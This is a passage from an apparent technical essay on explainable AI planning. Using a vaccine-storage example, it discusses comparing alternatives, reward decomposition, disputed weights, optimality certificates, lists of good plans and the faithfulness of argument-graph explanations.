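A planner can also fail to find a good version of the alternative in the time it has. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 constrained problems and gave the planner three minutes for most and six for the hardest. It failed to solve 86, although none was provably impossible. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. In the largest improvement, replacing a single action cut a plan's duration of 256 by about 85. If random constraints can improve a plan this much, a planner's first choice may be far from its best, and so may the version of the alternative it finds.

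The problem is worse in hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change, such as the slow warming of a refrigerator. Sarwar (2025) notes in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that planning in such systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. When a planner finds no plan that includes a repair, there may be none, or the search may have failed. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists. The software also repeatedly changes the constraints and replans until it finds a competitive version of the user's alternative. A pharmacist told that repair "doesn't work" should ask whether the planner proved that no such plan exists or only failed to find one.

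Even a perfect search covers only what the planner's model contains. If the model leaves out the pharmacy's ice boxes, no constraint will make the planner use them.

### An advocate for each alternative

A system built on language models can consider possibilities outside the planning model by assigning a separate advocate to each alternative. Each advocate is a copy of the language model with instructions to improve its option and then argue for it. The advocate for repair would try to remove the objections to it, for example by suggesting that somebody phone the technician about the spare part or put the stock in ice boxes. Every option has an advocate trying to improve it, unlike in Christiano's two-expert arrangement.

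The advocate's main weakness is that its freedom lets it make false claims, such as that the ice boxes will stay cold for eight hours when they last for three. Somebody must therefore check its claims before they count. A sensible division of work is for advocates to propose improvements and for the planner to add the confirmed ones to its model and replan.

Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things, so three advocates may all overlook the ice boxes. Generating more arguments doesn't necessarily improve judgments, as Han and colleagues' tests on debates showed. A weaker option may also win because it has a better advocate. Developers can test for this by making the advocates swap options and checking whether the ranking changes.

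### The fewest reasons that are enough

Once each option is in its best form, the planner can compare the options by splitting the value of each into components. The table shows invented figures for the vaccine example, before anyone mentions the ice boxes. The components are all measured in the same points, and costs and staff time are negative.

| Action | Doses saved | Appointments kept | Cost | Staff time | Total |
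|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 60 | 25 | −15 | −10 | 60 |
| Repair | 42 | 19 | −6 | −4 | 51 |
| Wait | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Moving beats repairing by 9 points, but the totals don't show why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, subtract one action's components from the other's. For each component *c*:

Δ*c* = value of *c* under the chosen action − value of *c* under the alternative

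Moving has advantages of 18 points for doses and 6 for appointments, and disadvantages of 9 for cost and 6 for staff time. The disadvantages total 15. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of all the disadvantages. To find it, a program starts with the largest advantage and keeps adding the next largest until the sum exceeds that total. Here it can stop after one step, because the 18 points for doses exceed 15. The planner can tell the pharmacist that the extra doses alone justify the extra cost and work, without mentioning appointments.

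When an explanation contains several advantages, a reviewer may want to know whether every one is necessary. Juozapaitis and colleagues show this with a second set, made up of disadvantages. They add up all the advantages in the explanation except the smallest, then find the fewest disadvantages that together exceed that sum. These disadvantages show that the chosen action would lose without the smallest advantage. If the chosen action is at least as good in every component, it has no disadvantages and both sets are empty.

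The idea comes from an earlier and stricter version by Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model of decisions over several steps, in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities and brings a reward. The value of a course of action is the sum

*V* = Σ λ(*s*) × ρ(*s*)

where ρ(*s*) is the reward in state *s* and λ(*s*) is the expected number of visits to it. Khan and colleagues treat each product in the sum as a possible reason. They look for the fewest reasons that prove the action better than every other action, even if each reason they leave out takes its worst possible value.

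Under a simplified version of this test, the explanation in the vaccine example needs two reasons. Suppose the worst possible scores are 0 for doses, 0 for appointments, −15 for cost and −10 for staff time. If the explanation mentions only doses, moving is guaranteed at least 60 − 15 − 10 = 35 points, which is less than the 51 for repair. If it also mentions appointments, moving is guaranteed at least 60. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer their own version because it uses the disadvantages that the planner actually predicted, which determined its choice.

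Khan and colleagues tested their method on a program that advises students on which courses to take. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed one reason and 48 needed two. On average, the competing action was worth 46% as much as the chosen one when one reason was enough, and 81% when two were needed. A long explanation is therefore a sign that the choice was close. Khan and colleagues also warn that a losing action can be the best at reaching some desirable state. In the vaccine example, waiting costs less than any other action, but that doesn't make it the best choice.

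### When the alternative improves

Suppose an advocate suggests the ice boxes, and the planner revises its repair plan to use them. More doses survive and more patients keep their appointments, but the staff have extra work and the hospital has to buy ice. The new invented scores for repair are 55, 22, −8 and −7, a total of 62.

| Comparison | Doses saved | Appointments kept | Cost | Staff time | Total |
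|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move minus repair | +18 | +6 | −9 | −6 | +9 |
| Move minus repair with ice boxes | +5 | +3 | −7 | −3 | −2 |

Moving now has advantages worth 8 points and disadvantages worth 10, so even all the advantages together don't outweigh the disadvantages. The original justification fails because it was based on a repair that wasn't the best one available. Its arithmetic was correct, and "the extra doses alone outweigh the cost and the work" was true for that repair. The same ice boxes also overturned the recommendation in the argument graph.

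The planner should now recommend repair, but with a much weaker justification. Repair is better than moving by 7 points on cost and 3 on staff time, and it needs both advantages to outweigh its 8 points of disadvantages. The explanation can't leave out either advantage, so the pharmacist can see how close the decision is.

### What the components can hide

Some planners learn the component values from experience, and Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In one of their tests, an agent moves around a grid that contains gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs. An earlier learning method trained each component separately, as though the agent would pursue only that reward from then on. In the square just below the treasure, the agent repeatedly walked into a wall instead of collecting the treasure, which would have ended the game. For walking into the wall, the gold component's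 prediction included gold that the agent would collect before the game ended, and the treasure component's prediction still included collecting the treasure later. The sum of these predictions was therefore highest for walking into the wall.

They solve this by first finding the action with the highest total, then updating every component as if the agent will take that action. They prove that the components then converge to the correct values, at least when the program can store a separate value for every state and action. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the decomposition to actor-critic methods, a wider class of learning methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes work that combines the decomposition with policies split into high-level and low-level parts to explain both the policy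 and individual actions to users.

All the components have to describe the same plan, and human planners can get this wrong too. Somebody might assume a refrigerated van when estimating how many doses would be saved, but assume that a nurse drives the vaccines over in her own car when estimating the cost. Each figure would be reasonable, but no single plan would achieve both.

They also shouldn't count one benefit twice. Saving a dose often saves an appointment, so the two largest components in the vaccine example overlap. If the pharmacist decides that half of each appointment score repeats the value of the doses, repair with ice boxes leads by 3.5 points instead of 2.

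### Disputed weights

The points in the table also contain a judgment about how much each component matters. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, make such judgments visible for a robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people. Their program takes one quality at a time, such as travel time, and looks for the best plan that improves it. It sets an upper limit on travel time, gives time very little weight otherwise, and plans again. The improvement must be noticeable, because an alternative almost identical to the chosen plan teaches the user little.

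The robot then fills in a template that states how much it could improve one quality, how this would affect the others, and that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. For instance, it might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would rise by 0.4. If no plan improves a quality, the robot reports that the quality already has its best possible value. In an experiment, such explanations helped people judge whether a plan matched a given set of priorities. But the judgment "is not worth" only reflects the designers' choice of weights, which reviewers may dispute.

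In the presentation *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, Garlan and colleagues (2021) give an example that weights travel time at 0.8 and safety and intrusiveness at 0.1 each. They ask which changes in the weights would lead to a different plan. They also describe software that helps people agree on weights. Each person compares the qualities in pairs, and the software checks whether the answers are consistent and whether people agree. If they don't, it suggests who could change which preference to reach agreement. This may produce a decision that everyone accepts, but people can agree on poor weights, and patients may have no part in the negotiation.

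A planner can sometimes avoid a dispute about weights by showing that its ranking holds over the whole plausible range. Suppose the reviewers accept that the weights for doses and cost could each be up to 20% higher or lower than in the table. Moving scores at least 3.6 points more than the repair without ice boxes throughout this range, so the pharmacist and the finance director can agree on that comparison even if they disagree about the weights within it.

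The improved repair, with ice boxes, leads moving by 2 points at the original weights. Its lead falls to 1 point if doses count for 20% more, and to 0.6 if cost counts for 20% less. But if both weights change, moving leads by 0.4, which testing one weight at a time would have missed. Because the totals are weighted sums, the planner only has to check the combinations of highest and lowest weights, of which there are 16 for four components. If the ranking changes anywhere in the range, the planner can still recommend an action, but it has to tell the reviewers which disagreement the recommendation depends on.

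### Uncertain and irreversible outcomes

A component's value can also be an average of very different outcomes. Suppose the 60 points for the doses saved by moving combine a 75% chance that the journey goes well and saves doses worth 80 points with a 25% chance that the whole stock spoils. If the other scores stay the same, the total for moving is 80 times the probability of a good journey. Moving beats the plain repair only if that probability is above 64%, and beats the repair with ice boxes only if it is above 77.5%. The pharmacist and the planner could therefore agree on every value and still disagree about the action because one of them thinks the driver is slightly more likely to succeed.

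Khan and colleagues' explanations help here because they report both how often an action is likely to lead to an outcome and how much that outcome contributes. But some reviewers would object to a 25% chance of losing everything even if the average were higher. Decision theorists can allow for this by giving more weight to losing the last doses than the first. Another option is to reject any plan that exceeds a set limit, such as a 10% chance of losing the stock. Unlike with a weight, no advantage can make up for exceeding the limit.

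How many choices an action leaves open also matters when harm could be irreversible. If the vaccines go into ice boxes and the technician arrives without the part, the pharmacist can still move them. A comparison between fixed plans leaves out this option and so undervalues the ice boxes. A planner that includes later decisions in its values accounts for the option, but its explanation may not mention it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly state that an action was the only one to avoid a dead end, although a reader could infer this from how rarely the action leads to bad states.

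The second is that some losses, unlike lost money, can't be reversed, such as the death of a patient because the hospital's only rabies vaccine spoiled. If the planner counts that dose as one among a thousand, the harm barely affects the total, so it needs its own component. Some people would give extra weight to every irreversible harm, because nobody can correct the mistake if the estimates were wrong. This seems reasonable for large harms, but it doesn't automatically favour caution, because waiting can also cause irreversible harm if vaccines spoil in the meantime.

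### Can every consideration go on one scale?

Suppose the planner also considers leaving the vaccines in the warm refrigerator and using them without telling the patients. This option might score 70 for doses and 30 for appointments, with no cost and no extra work, for a total of 100, which is higher than any other option. One could object that the planner has overvalued doses that may no longer work. Many people would object even if most of the doses turned out to be fine, because patients have a right to know what they are receiving.

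A large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty, such as 50 points that the planner subtracts for deceiving patients. In the nurse-scheduling program described earlier, for example, sparing three nurses a split in their days off counts for more than staffing a night shift properly. If a right can't be outweighed, the planner should remove the actions that violate it before comparing the rest. Krarup and colleagues describe an extension of their software that could help. Given a moral principle and the ethical values of actions and outcomes, it shows whether a plan is permissible under the principle and explains why.

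Defenders of a single scale reply that absolute rules fail under uncertainty. Moving the vaccines by road carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. Nobody may drive if the duty not to kill forbids every such risk. If the duty permits risks below some level, somebody has decided how much risk a given benefit justifies, which looks like weighing. They also point out that hospitals make such trade-offs whenever they set a budget, and that explicit weights at least let people criticise those trade-offs.

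They also have a mathematical argument. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, a single utility scale can represent them. One condition is that she can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good. Another is continuity: if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. But somebody who believes in absolute rights rejects continuity, because she wouldn't accept any chance of the worst outcome if it involved violating a right. The theorem assumes these conditions, so it can't prove to her that she ought to accept them.

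Other critics reject the first condition. Suppose the pharmacist can't decide between keeping a promise to one patient and saving 200 doses for strangers. If the options were equal, one more dose should make saving the doses better, but she may be just as undecided at 201. Some philosophers conclude that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. Defenders of a single scale answer that she may not know her own ranking precisely, and that more thought would reveal it.

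Even designers who use a single scale can find that it fits some concerns poorly. Sukkerd and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of a robot's "intrusiveness" scores has no well-defined meaning, so their explanations report how many places the robot would disturb and how badly. But the planner still adds those scores to time and collisions when it chooses a route, so the explanation describes intrusiveness in more detail than the single number the planner used.

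A single scale is easiest to justify where people accept trade-offs, as they do between cost and staff time. It is much harder to justify for deceiving patients, where the total mainly reflects the penalty someone chose. A planner can therefore exclude forbidden actions first and use weights only to compare the rest. If it still can't rank two actions without a weight that reasonable reviewers reject, it should report that neither outweighs the other and let the pharmacist choose.

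## When have enough alternatives been considered?

The planner's case for moving the vaccines held up against repairing the refrigerator and against waiting, but it failed once somebody thought of the ice boxes. Comparing the listed options can't rule out a better one that nobody listed. Ideally, the planner would prove that no available action is better than the chosen one, so that the list would no longer matter. Classical planners can sometimes prove this when the quality of a plan is the total cost of its actions.

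### Proving that no plan is better

To show that a plan is the best one, a planner must show that the plan works as well as claimed and that no better plan exists. Anyone can check the plan by going through its steps, but the absence of a better plan is harder to check because it has no steps to go through. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes this imbalance in a project that looked for the smallest circuits for a given calculation. Three independent checks covered the circuits themselves, but 121 claims that no smaller circuit existed relied on the unchecked output of a solver, a program that either finds a solution or reports that there is none.

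Solvers sometimes claim optimality wrongly. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, did so nine times on four problems. The researchers found the errors by having their own program write out proofs. When Pandey did the same for the circuits, a separate checker confirmed 111 of the 121 claims, and a simple counting argument confirmed the other ten. Nobody could have known beforehand that all of them were correct.

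Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, bring such proofs to planning. Their certificate centres on an invariant, a statement about the current state and the cost so far that stays true whatever actions the planner takes. To prove that no plan costs less than some bound *B*, the certificate has to show that:

1. the statement is true at the start, when the cost is zero;
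2. if it is true before an action, it is true afterwards;
3. it is false in any goal state reached for less than *B*.

In the earlier blocks-world problem, all three blocks start out of place, and the plan moves one block in each of its three steps. The statement "the steps taken plus the blocks out of place come to at least three" is true at the start, since 0 + 3 = 3. It stays true because each action adds a step and puts at most one block in its place, so the sum never falls. In the goal state no block is out of place, so any plan that reaches it must have at least three steps. This proves that no two-step plan exists without anyone having to list the two-step plans.

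In Dold and colleagues' design, one program checks the plan and adds up its cost, and another checks the certificate against the original task. The second program relies only on the rules of proof, so a bug in the planner can't make it accept a false certificate. The bound that the certificate proves can be lower than the plan's cost. If a plan costs 20 and the certificate proves that no plan costs less than 18, a better plan may exist, but it would save at most 2. That may be all a reviewer needs, since she wants to know whether any alternative is clearly better.

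These certificates cover one task at a time. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) instead proves once, for a whole family of tasks, that the planner's heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost of a plan. The planner uses A*, a search method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. With a heuristic that never overestimates, such as counting the blocks out of place, A* returns a lowest-cost plan. A language model writes the heuristic and the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The model succeeded in all 13 families of tasks, at an average of $17.30 each.

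With five minutes per task, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner that doesn't produce such proofs, solved 272. The planner still found no provably optimal plan for about 70% of the tasks, many of which were deliberately large.

Checking a proof can also take longer than finding the answer. In Pandey's project, checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), which deals with another kind of optimisation problem, the median was about 43 times. At that ratio, an answer found in two minutes would take almost an hour and a half to check, which is too long for a pharmacist whose vaccines are getting warm.

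### What the proof covers

An optimality certificate proves that a plan is optimal given the planner's model, goal and list of possible actions. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still produce plans that are unsafe or too expensive in reality. They found an example in a set of competition problems about robots painting floor tiles. One problem listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have moved onto it. A planner could have proved that a plan involving this collision was optimal. The researchers noticed the mistake only because their planner checks certain assumptions about each task before it relies on the proof.

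Translating a problem from ordinary language into a mathematical model creates a similar gap. *RPX* (2026) describes a system for certifying that one mathematical model can replace another. Its guarantee covers only the models supplied, so the translation must be validated separately.

A certificate for moving the vaccines could therefore be flawless and still mislead the pharmacist, because the model may omit the closed road or the ice boxes. The goal may also be wrong. The planner might look for the cheapest plan that saves most of the stock, when she would pay more to save all of it. Within the model, a certificate can replace the list of alternatives, but people still have to ask what the model leaves out.

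### Lists of good plans

A reviewer who doubts the planner's cost measure may prefer several good plans to one plan proven optimal. Planning researchers have developed several ways to produce such plans, which *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) brings under one definition. *Polyscene* (2026) gives a general definition of diverse planning, the last entry in the table.

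| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Top-k | *k* plans, with no cheaper plan left out |
| Top-quality | Every plan that costs at most *q* |
| Unordered top-quality | The same, but one ordering of each set of actions is enough |
| Subset top-quality | The same, but without plans that only add actions to a listed plan |
| Loopless top-quality | Every plan that costs at most *q* and never returns to an earlier state |
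| Diverse | At most *k* plans within a cost limit, chosen to differ from each other |

The *k* lowest-cost plans may be nearly identical. Suppose that moving the vaccines involves phoning the other hospital, booking a driver, packing the boxes and signing a form, in any order. These four actions have 24 orderings, all with the same cost. A pharmacist who asked for the 20 best plans could receive the same four actions in 20 different orders, and no plan that involves repair. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) gives a smaller example, in which a drone visits two places and each order counts as a separate plan. It also notes that if a plan can include a loop of zero-cost actions, infinitely many plans can tie for best.

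Unordered planning removes the reorderings, and subset planning removes padded plans, such as the five-step blocks-world plan that put a block back and took it off again. But order sometimes matters. Phoning the other hospital after the van has left is worse than phoning first, even if both plans have the same cost in the model. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) therefore proposes treating only some reorderings as different plans.

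Katz and colleagues also show how to certify that a top-quality list is complete. A program changes the task to forbid every listed plan, then proves that the changed task has no plan with cost *q* or less. For the shortened lists, the program also forbids the omitted reorderings or padded versions of listed plans. The lists can safely omit these plans because each costs at least as much as a listed plan that represents it.

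Diverse planning offers no such assurance. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) recommends diverse planning when the planner doesn't know what the user wants, because a varied list is more likely to contain a plan close to what she prefers. That paper requires a minimum distance between any two plans. According to *Behaviour Planning* (2024), many later systems generate a large number of plans and then pick a varied subset, sometimes by adding up a score for every pair.

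Adding up the differences between pairs of plans can score two pairs of near-copies higher than four evenly spread plans. For example, four plans might differ only in the share of the stock they move. If they move none, a third, two thirds and all of it, the six differences add up to about 3.3. If two move almost nothing and two move almost everything, the total is about 4. Requiring a minimum distance between plans would rule out the second set.

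A more serious problem is that plans with similar actions can have very different values. Repair with ice boxes differs from plain repair by only a few actions, so a diverse planner that compares plans by their actions might discard it as a near-copy, even though it scores 11 points higher. To justify leaving out an alternative, the planner has to show that some plan on the list is at least nearly as good.

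### A test of sufficiency

The following test is an original derivation, not a published result. Let *V*(*a*) be the total score of an action *a* in its best available form. Suppose that:

- every available alternative *a* scores at most *e* more than some listed alternative *l*, so *V*(*a*) ≤ *V*(*l*) + *e*;
- the chosen action *c* beats every listed alternative by at least *m*, so *V*(*c*) ≥ *V*(*l*) + *m*.

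Subtracting the first from the second gives:

*V*(*c*) − *V*(*a*) ≥ (*V*(*l*) + *m*) − (*V*(*l*) + *e*) = *m* − *e*

The chosen action therefore beats every available alternative, listed or not, by at least *m* − *e*. If *m* − *e* is negative, an alternative could be better, but by no more than *e* − *m*.

In the vaccine example, moving beats plain repair, its closest rival, by 9 points, so *m* is 9. Repair with ice boxes scores 11 points more than plain repair. If no other alternative exceeds the list by more than 11 points, *e* is 11 and the guarantee is 9 − 11 = −2. This exactly matches how far moving falls short of repair with ice boxes, because the ice boxes improved the option that was already closest.

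The guarantee can be negative even when no better alternative exists. Suppose the ice boxes had improved waiting from 30 points to 41 and had done nothing for repair. The guarantee would still be −2, but moving would beat every option by at least 9. The planner can get a more precise result by calculating *m* − *e* separately for each listed alternative and its variants, then taking the smallest value. Moving beats waiting by 30 points but repair by only 9, so a version of repair would need a much smaller improvement to overtake it. The pharmacist should therefore spend her time looking for better ways to repair.

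Finding *e* is the difficult part. Within a planning model, the planner can get it from a certificate. Outside one, it can start from a deliberately optimistic estimate. For example, if saving every dose were worth 80 points and keeping every appointment 30 (both invented figures), no action could score more than 110, so none could beat moving, which scores 60, by more than 50. That bound is valid but too loose to be useful. The planner can tighten it by subtracting points that every plan must lose.

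Trying variations on the listed options isn't a reliable way to estimate *e*, because it would miss the half-empty refrigerator in the hospital's laboratory. Using that refrigerator isn't a version of moving to another hospital, repairing or waiting.

### What to list when there is no bound

Outside a formal model, most planners will have no reliable value for *e*, but they can still include the kinds of alternatives that people most often regret leaving out.

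Doing nothing belongs on every list because comparing the other options with it shows whether any action is worth taking. In the vaccine example, doing nothing means leaving the stock in the failed refrigerator, which is different from waiting for a replacement. Waiting should be listed separately when new information is expected soon. If the technician will know about the spare part in ten minutes, a short delay may spoil a few doses but prevent a needless journey. The planner could also ask a person. For example, the manufacturer may be able to say how long each vaccine tolerates room temperature, which could change the value of every other option.

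A smaller or reversible step keeps other options open. The pharmacist could send only the scarcest vaccines to the other hospital, or put everything in ice boxes while she decides.

Combinations are harder to cover, because even ten compatible actions can be combined in 1,023 ways, too many to review one by one. The planner can use the argument graph to narrow the search. If the main objection to an option has no answer, the planner can look for a second action that would answer it. For example, adding the ice boxes answered the objection that the stock would warm up during the repair.

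Finally, the list should include any alternative that a reviewer names, with a reason if the planner rejects it without a full comparison. Reviewers know about local details such as laboratory refrigerators and closed roads. A ward nurse may know more about these than the pharmacist, so it helps to ask people with different jobs.

### How ArgEval got from 179 treatments to nine

The language model in ArgEval, the system that builds a graph for each treatment, found 179 treatment entries in four guidelines on brain tumours. Dejl and colleagues kept an entry only if it was the most specific of its kind, appeared in at least three of the guidelines, and wasn't a combination of treatments. This left nine: surgery, two schedules of radiotherapy, four kinds of chemotherapy, electric field therapy and the drug bevacizumab. The oncologist who reviewed the list found that it covered the most common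 single treatments, along with some less relevant ones.

Excluding combinations was a reasonable way to keep an experiment manageable, but the same rule would cause problems in a clinic. The usual treatment for fit patients with glioblastoma is surgery followed by radiotherapy together with the drug temozolomide. ArgEval can give high scores to all three, but it can't compare the combination with any one of them alone. The rule excluded combinations by their position in the model's hierarchy of treatments, so PCV, which is a mixture of three drugs, stayed on the list.

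Requiring three mentions favours older treatments. Of the four guidelines, one dates from 2014, one from 2018 and two from 2025. A treatment that doctors adopted after 2018 could appear in only two of them, so the rule would exclude it however good it was. The rule is a poor way to find the strongest alternative, although it filters out treatments that only one group of experts supports.

None of the nine is comfort care without treatment of the tumour. The test cases included patients aged 85 and patients with a Karnofsky score of 10, which means they were close to death. ArgEval can give every treatment a low score for such a patient, but it never constructs the strongest case for relieving the symptoms without treating the disease. A hospital that used this kind of filter should at least publish the rule and the 170 discarded entries, so that a doctor could ask for one to be restored.

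### A legal standard

United States environmental law has dealt with this question since the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970. The act requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement, including a discussion of alternatives, before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. For decades, the details came from regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality first issued in 1978. The regulations described the comparison of alternatives as the heart of the statement and required agencies to explain briefly why they had dropped any alternative from detailed study.

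In 1981 the Council advised that an agency deciding how much of a forest to protect as wilderness, a choice with endless variants, could study 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent. This resembles the test of sufficiency, since any other percentage is close to one on the list. It works if the effects change gradually, but it would miss a sharp increase in benefit at, say, 62 percent, where the protected area first covers a river's whole catchment.

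The Act, as amended in 2023, requires "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. If one alternative is to take no action, the agency must also analyse any negative environmental effects of not acting. The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, so the remaining rules come from the statute, court decisions and each agency's own procedures.

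A few weeks later, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference, accepting their choices about which effects and feasible alternatives to examine, and in how much detail, as long as those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

An agency can still narrow the list in advance by the way it defines its purpose. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected an environmental impact statement that considered only ways to supply two groups of water users from a single source. The Corps had defined the project that way, so it never studied supplying each group separately. Likewise, if a planner's goal is "get the vaccines to a working refrigerator elsewhere", repairing the current refrigerator doesn't count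 as an alternative.

The requirement to consider inaction and the warning about narrow goals both apply well to AI planners, but the courts' deference to agencies does not. Courts defer partly because Congress gave agencies the decision and judges lack the agencies' expertise. Here, the pharmacist is responsible for the vaccines, and the planner has to convince her. The Act also requires an agency only to examine the alternatives properly, not to choose the best one, so a list that would satisfy a court may still omit the best option.

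### How weak alternatives flatter a choice

Absurd alternatives, such as throwing the vaccines away or posting them to the other hospital, don't test a planner's choice. Adding seven of them lets the planner report that its action beat nine alternatives instead of two, which may seem more convincing, but it doesn't help the list pass the test of sufficiency. Absurd alternatives can't raise *m*, which depends only on the closest rival, and they don't reduce *e*, because no good alternative resembles them. A reviewer can also find alternatives that contribute nothing to the guarantee by removing each one in turn and checking whether the guarantee changes.

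Padding does more damage when the planner scales its scores from the worst listed option to the best. Suppose repair costs $200 and moving costs $500. On a scale from 0 to 1, repair gets 1 for cost and moving gets 0. Adding a refrigerated helicopter at $10,200 leaves repair at 1 but raises moving to 0.97, so the two now score almost the same on cost. Even if the helicopter is never chosen, adding it could change which of the other two options wins. Fixed scales, such as the points in the vaccine table, avoid this problem.

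Adding an option can also change the result in an argument graph where options attack one another. Take the first vaccine graph, where "move" scored 0.75 and "repair" scored 0.60 before anyone mentioned the ice boxes. Somebody suggests storing the vaccines in the hospital kitchen's refrigerator until the technician finishes. This would make the journey unnecessary but is compatible with repair, so "kitchen" and "move" attack each other and neither new attack touches "repair". Suppose "kitchen" has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of 0.5. Because the attacks run in a circle, the program has to repeat the DF-QuAD calculation until the scores settle:

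| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Repair | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | – | 0.45 |

"Kitchen" comes last, but "repair" now ranks above "move", although the planner has no new information about the road, the technician or the other hospital. If the reason were that a journey is harder to justify when a kitchen refrigerator is available, the pharmacist would expect "kitchen" to rank first, not "repair". The score for "move" now depends on how many alternatives there are as well as on how good moving is.

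The treatments in Yin and colleagues' medical graph attack each other, so adding a fourth treatment could change how the first three rank. ArgEval avoids this problem by scoring each treatment in its own tree. Designers who want to keep the attacks can have the planner recalculate each pair of options without the others and report any pair whose order changes. Yin and colleagues mention earlier work by Kampik, Čyras and Alarcón that identifies which changes to a graph caused two arguments to swap places.

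### When to stop looking

If the planner has a bound, it can stop once any shortfall allowed by *m* − *e* is too small to matter to the reviewer. If she would ignore a difference of 3 points, a guarantee of −2 is good enough, because the chosen action is then at most 2 points worse than any alternative. The same rule applies to the vaccine example until somebody finds the better repair, after which there is no reason not to choose it.

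Without a bound, the planner has to weigh the expected benefit of more searching against the expected loss from delay. Suppose another half hour of searching has a 10% chance of finding an option that is 11 points better, for an expected gain of 1.1 points. If doses worth 2 points would spoil in that time, the planner should stop searching and act. But if the pharmacist first puts the stock in ice boxes, the delay may spoil almost nothing, which would make a longer search worthwhile.

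A run of failed suggestions is also some evidence that enough alternatives have been considered. If 30 independent suggestions have produced nothing better, the chance that the next one will be better is probably below 10%. This estimate comes from the rule of three in statistics, which puts the upper limit on that chance, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of suggestions. The rule applies only to suggestions from the same source, so 30 failed suggestions from a language model reveal little about what a nurse would suggest.

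Comparing two separate lists of options can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times, and the same arithmetic works for options. If the planner lists eight, the pharmacist lists six and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found ten, so about two are missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If the planner and the pharmacist tend to overlook the same options, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

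Often the search ends because time runs out. The 2023 amendments, for example, normally limit a full environmental statement to two years and 150 pages. A deadline is a legitimate reason to stop, but it isn't evidence that nothing better exists. In a draft, Pandey nearly described four circuits as resisting certification because their proofs had exceeded a time limit, but all four passed when the checker ran without the limit. A planner should therefore record whether it stopped because of a bound, a run of failures or a deadline, and what it would have tried next.

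## Does the graph state the planner's real reasons?

A graph can give good reasons for moving the vaccines even if the planner chose the move for entirely different reasons. A justification is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice. Whether a graph is faithful depends on how it was made. A program may calculate the choice from the graph, or build the graph from the model that a symbolic planner searched. A language model may instead choose first and write the graph afterwards.

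### When the choice comes from the graph

Dejl and colleagues describe graphs like ArgEval's as "faithful by construction", unlike language models' free-text explanations, because the program calculates its recommendations from the graphs. This is correct for the calculation, since changing a base score changes the option's strength by the amount the formula gives. It would no longer be correct if a language model received the strengths and then picked an option for other reasons.

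But the claim covers only the last step, because an opaque language model wrote the arguments, set their base scores and extracted the facts of the case. In one of Dejl and colleagues' cases, ArgEval rated surgery too highly for a patient whose tumour was in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The general graph contained the right objections, but the language model that read the case description hadn't recognised that they applied, so the program deleted them. The remaining graph recorded the calculation accurately but didn't show why the objections were missing.

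Base scores can hide even more. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) includes the prompt for one such system, which has the model rate its confidence that an argument makes a compelling case for or against a claim, considering both the argument's accuracy and how well it supports or refutes the claim. If the model already leans toward one conclusion, that could easily affect the score.

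In the vaccine example, a slight initial preference for moving would be enough to change the result. If that preference led the language model to give the free space at the other hospital a base score of 0.85 instead of 0.80, moving would overtake repair with ice boxes. The pharmacist could see the 0.85, but not that a preference had raised it.

*ARGORA* (2026) excludes base scores of exactly 0 and 1, because extreme scores can dominate the result and make the supports and attacks irrelevant. It averages separate scores for relevance, evidence and logic. *MArgE* (2025) scores arguments with a different language model from the ones that wrote them. This makes it harder for a writing model's preference to set the weights, but the scoring model is just as opaque, and the writing models' output still determines which arguments are included.

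### When the graph comes from a planning model

This kind of graph is faithful only if the planner's search used the same model entries that the program turned into arguments, and if every comparison in the graph affected the choice.

The entries normally match if the planner and the program use the same file. They may differ if somebody updates the file after the planner has chosen an action, or if the translation into English changes the meaning of a condition.

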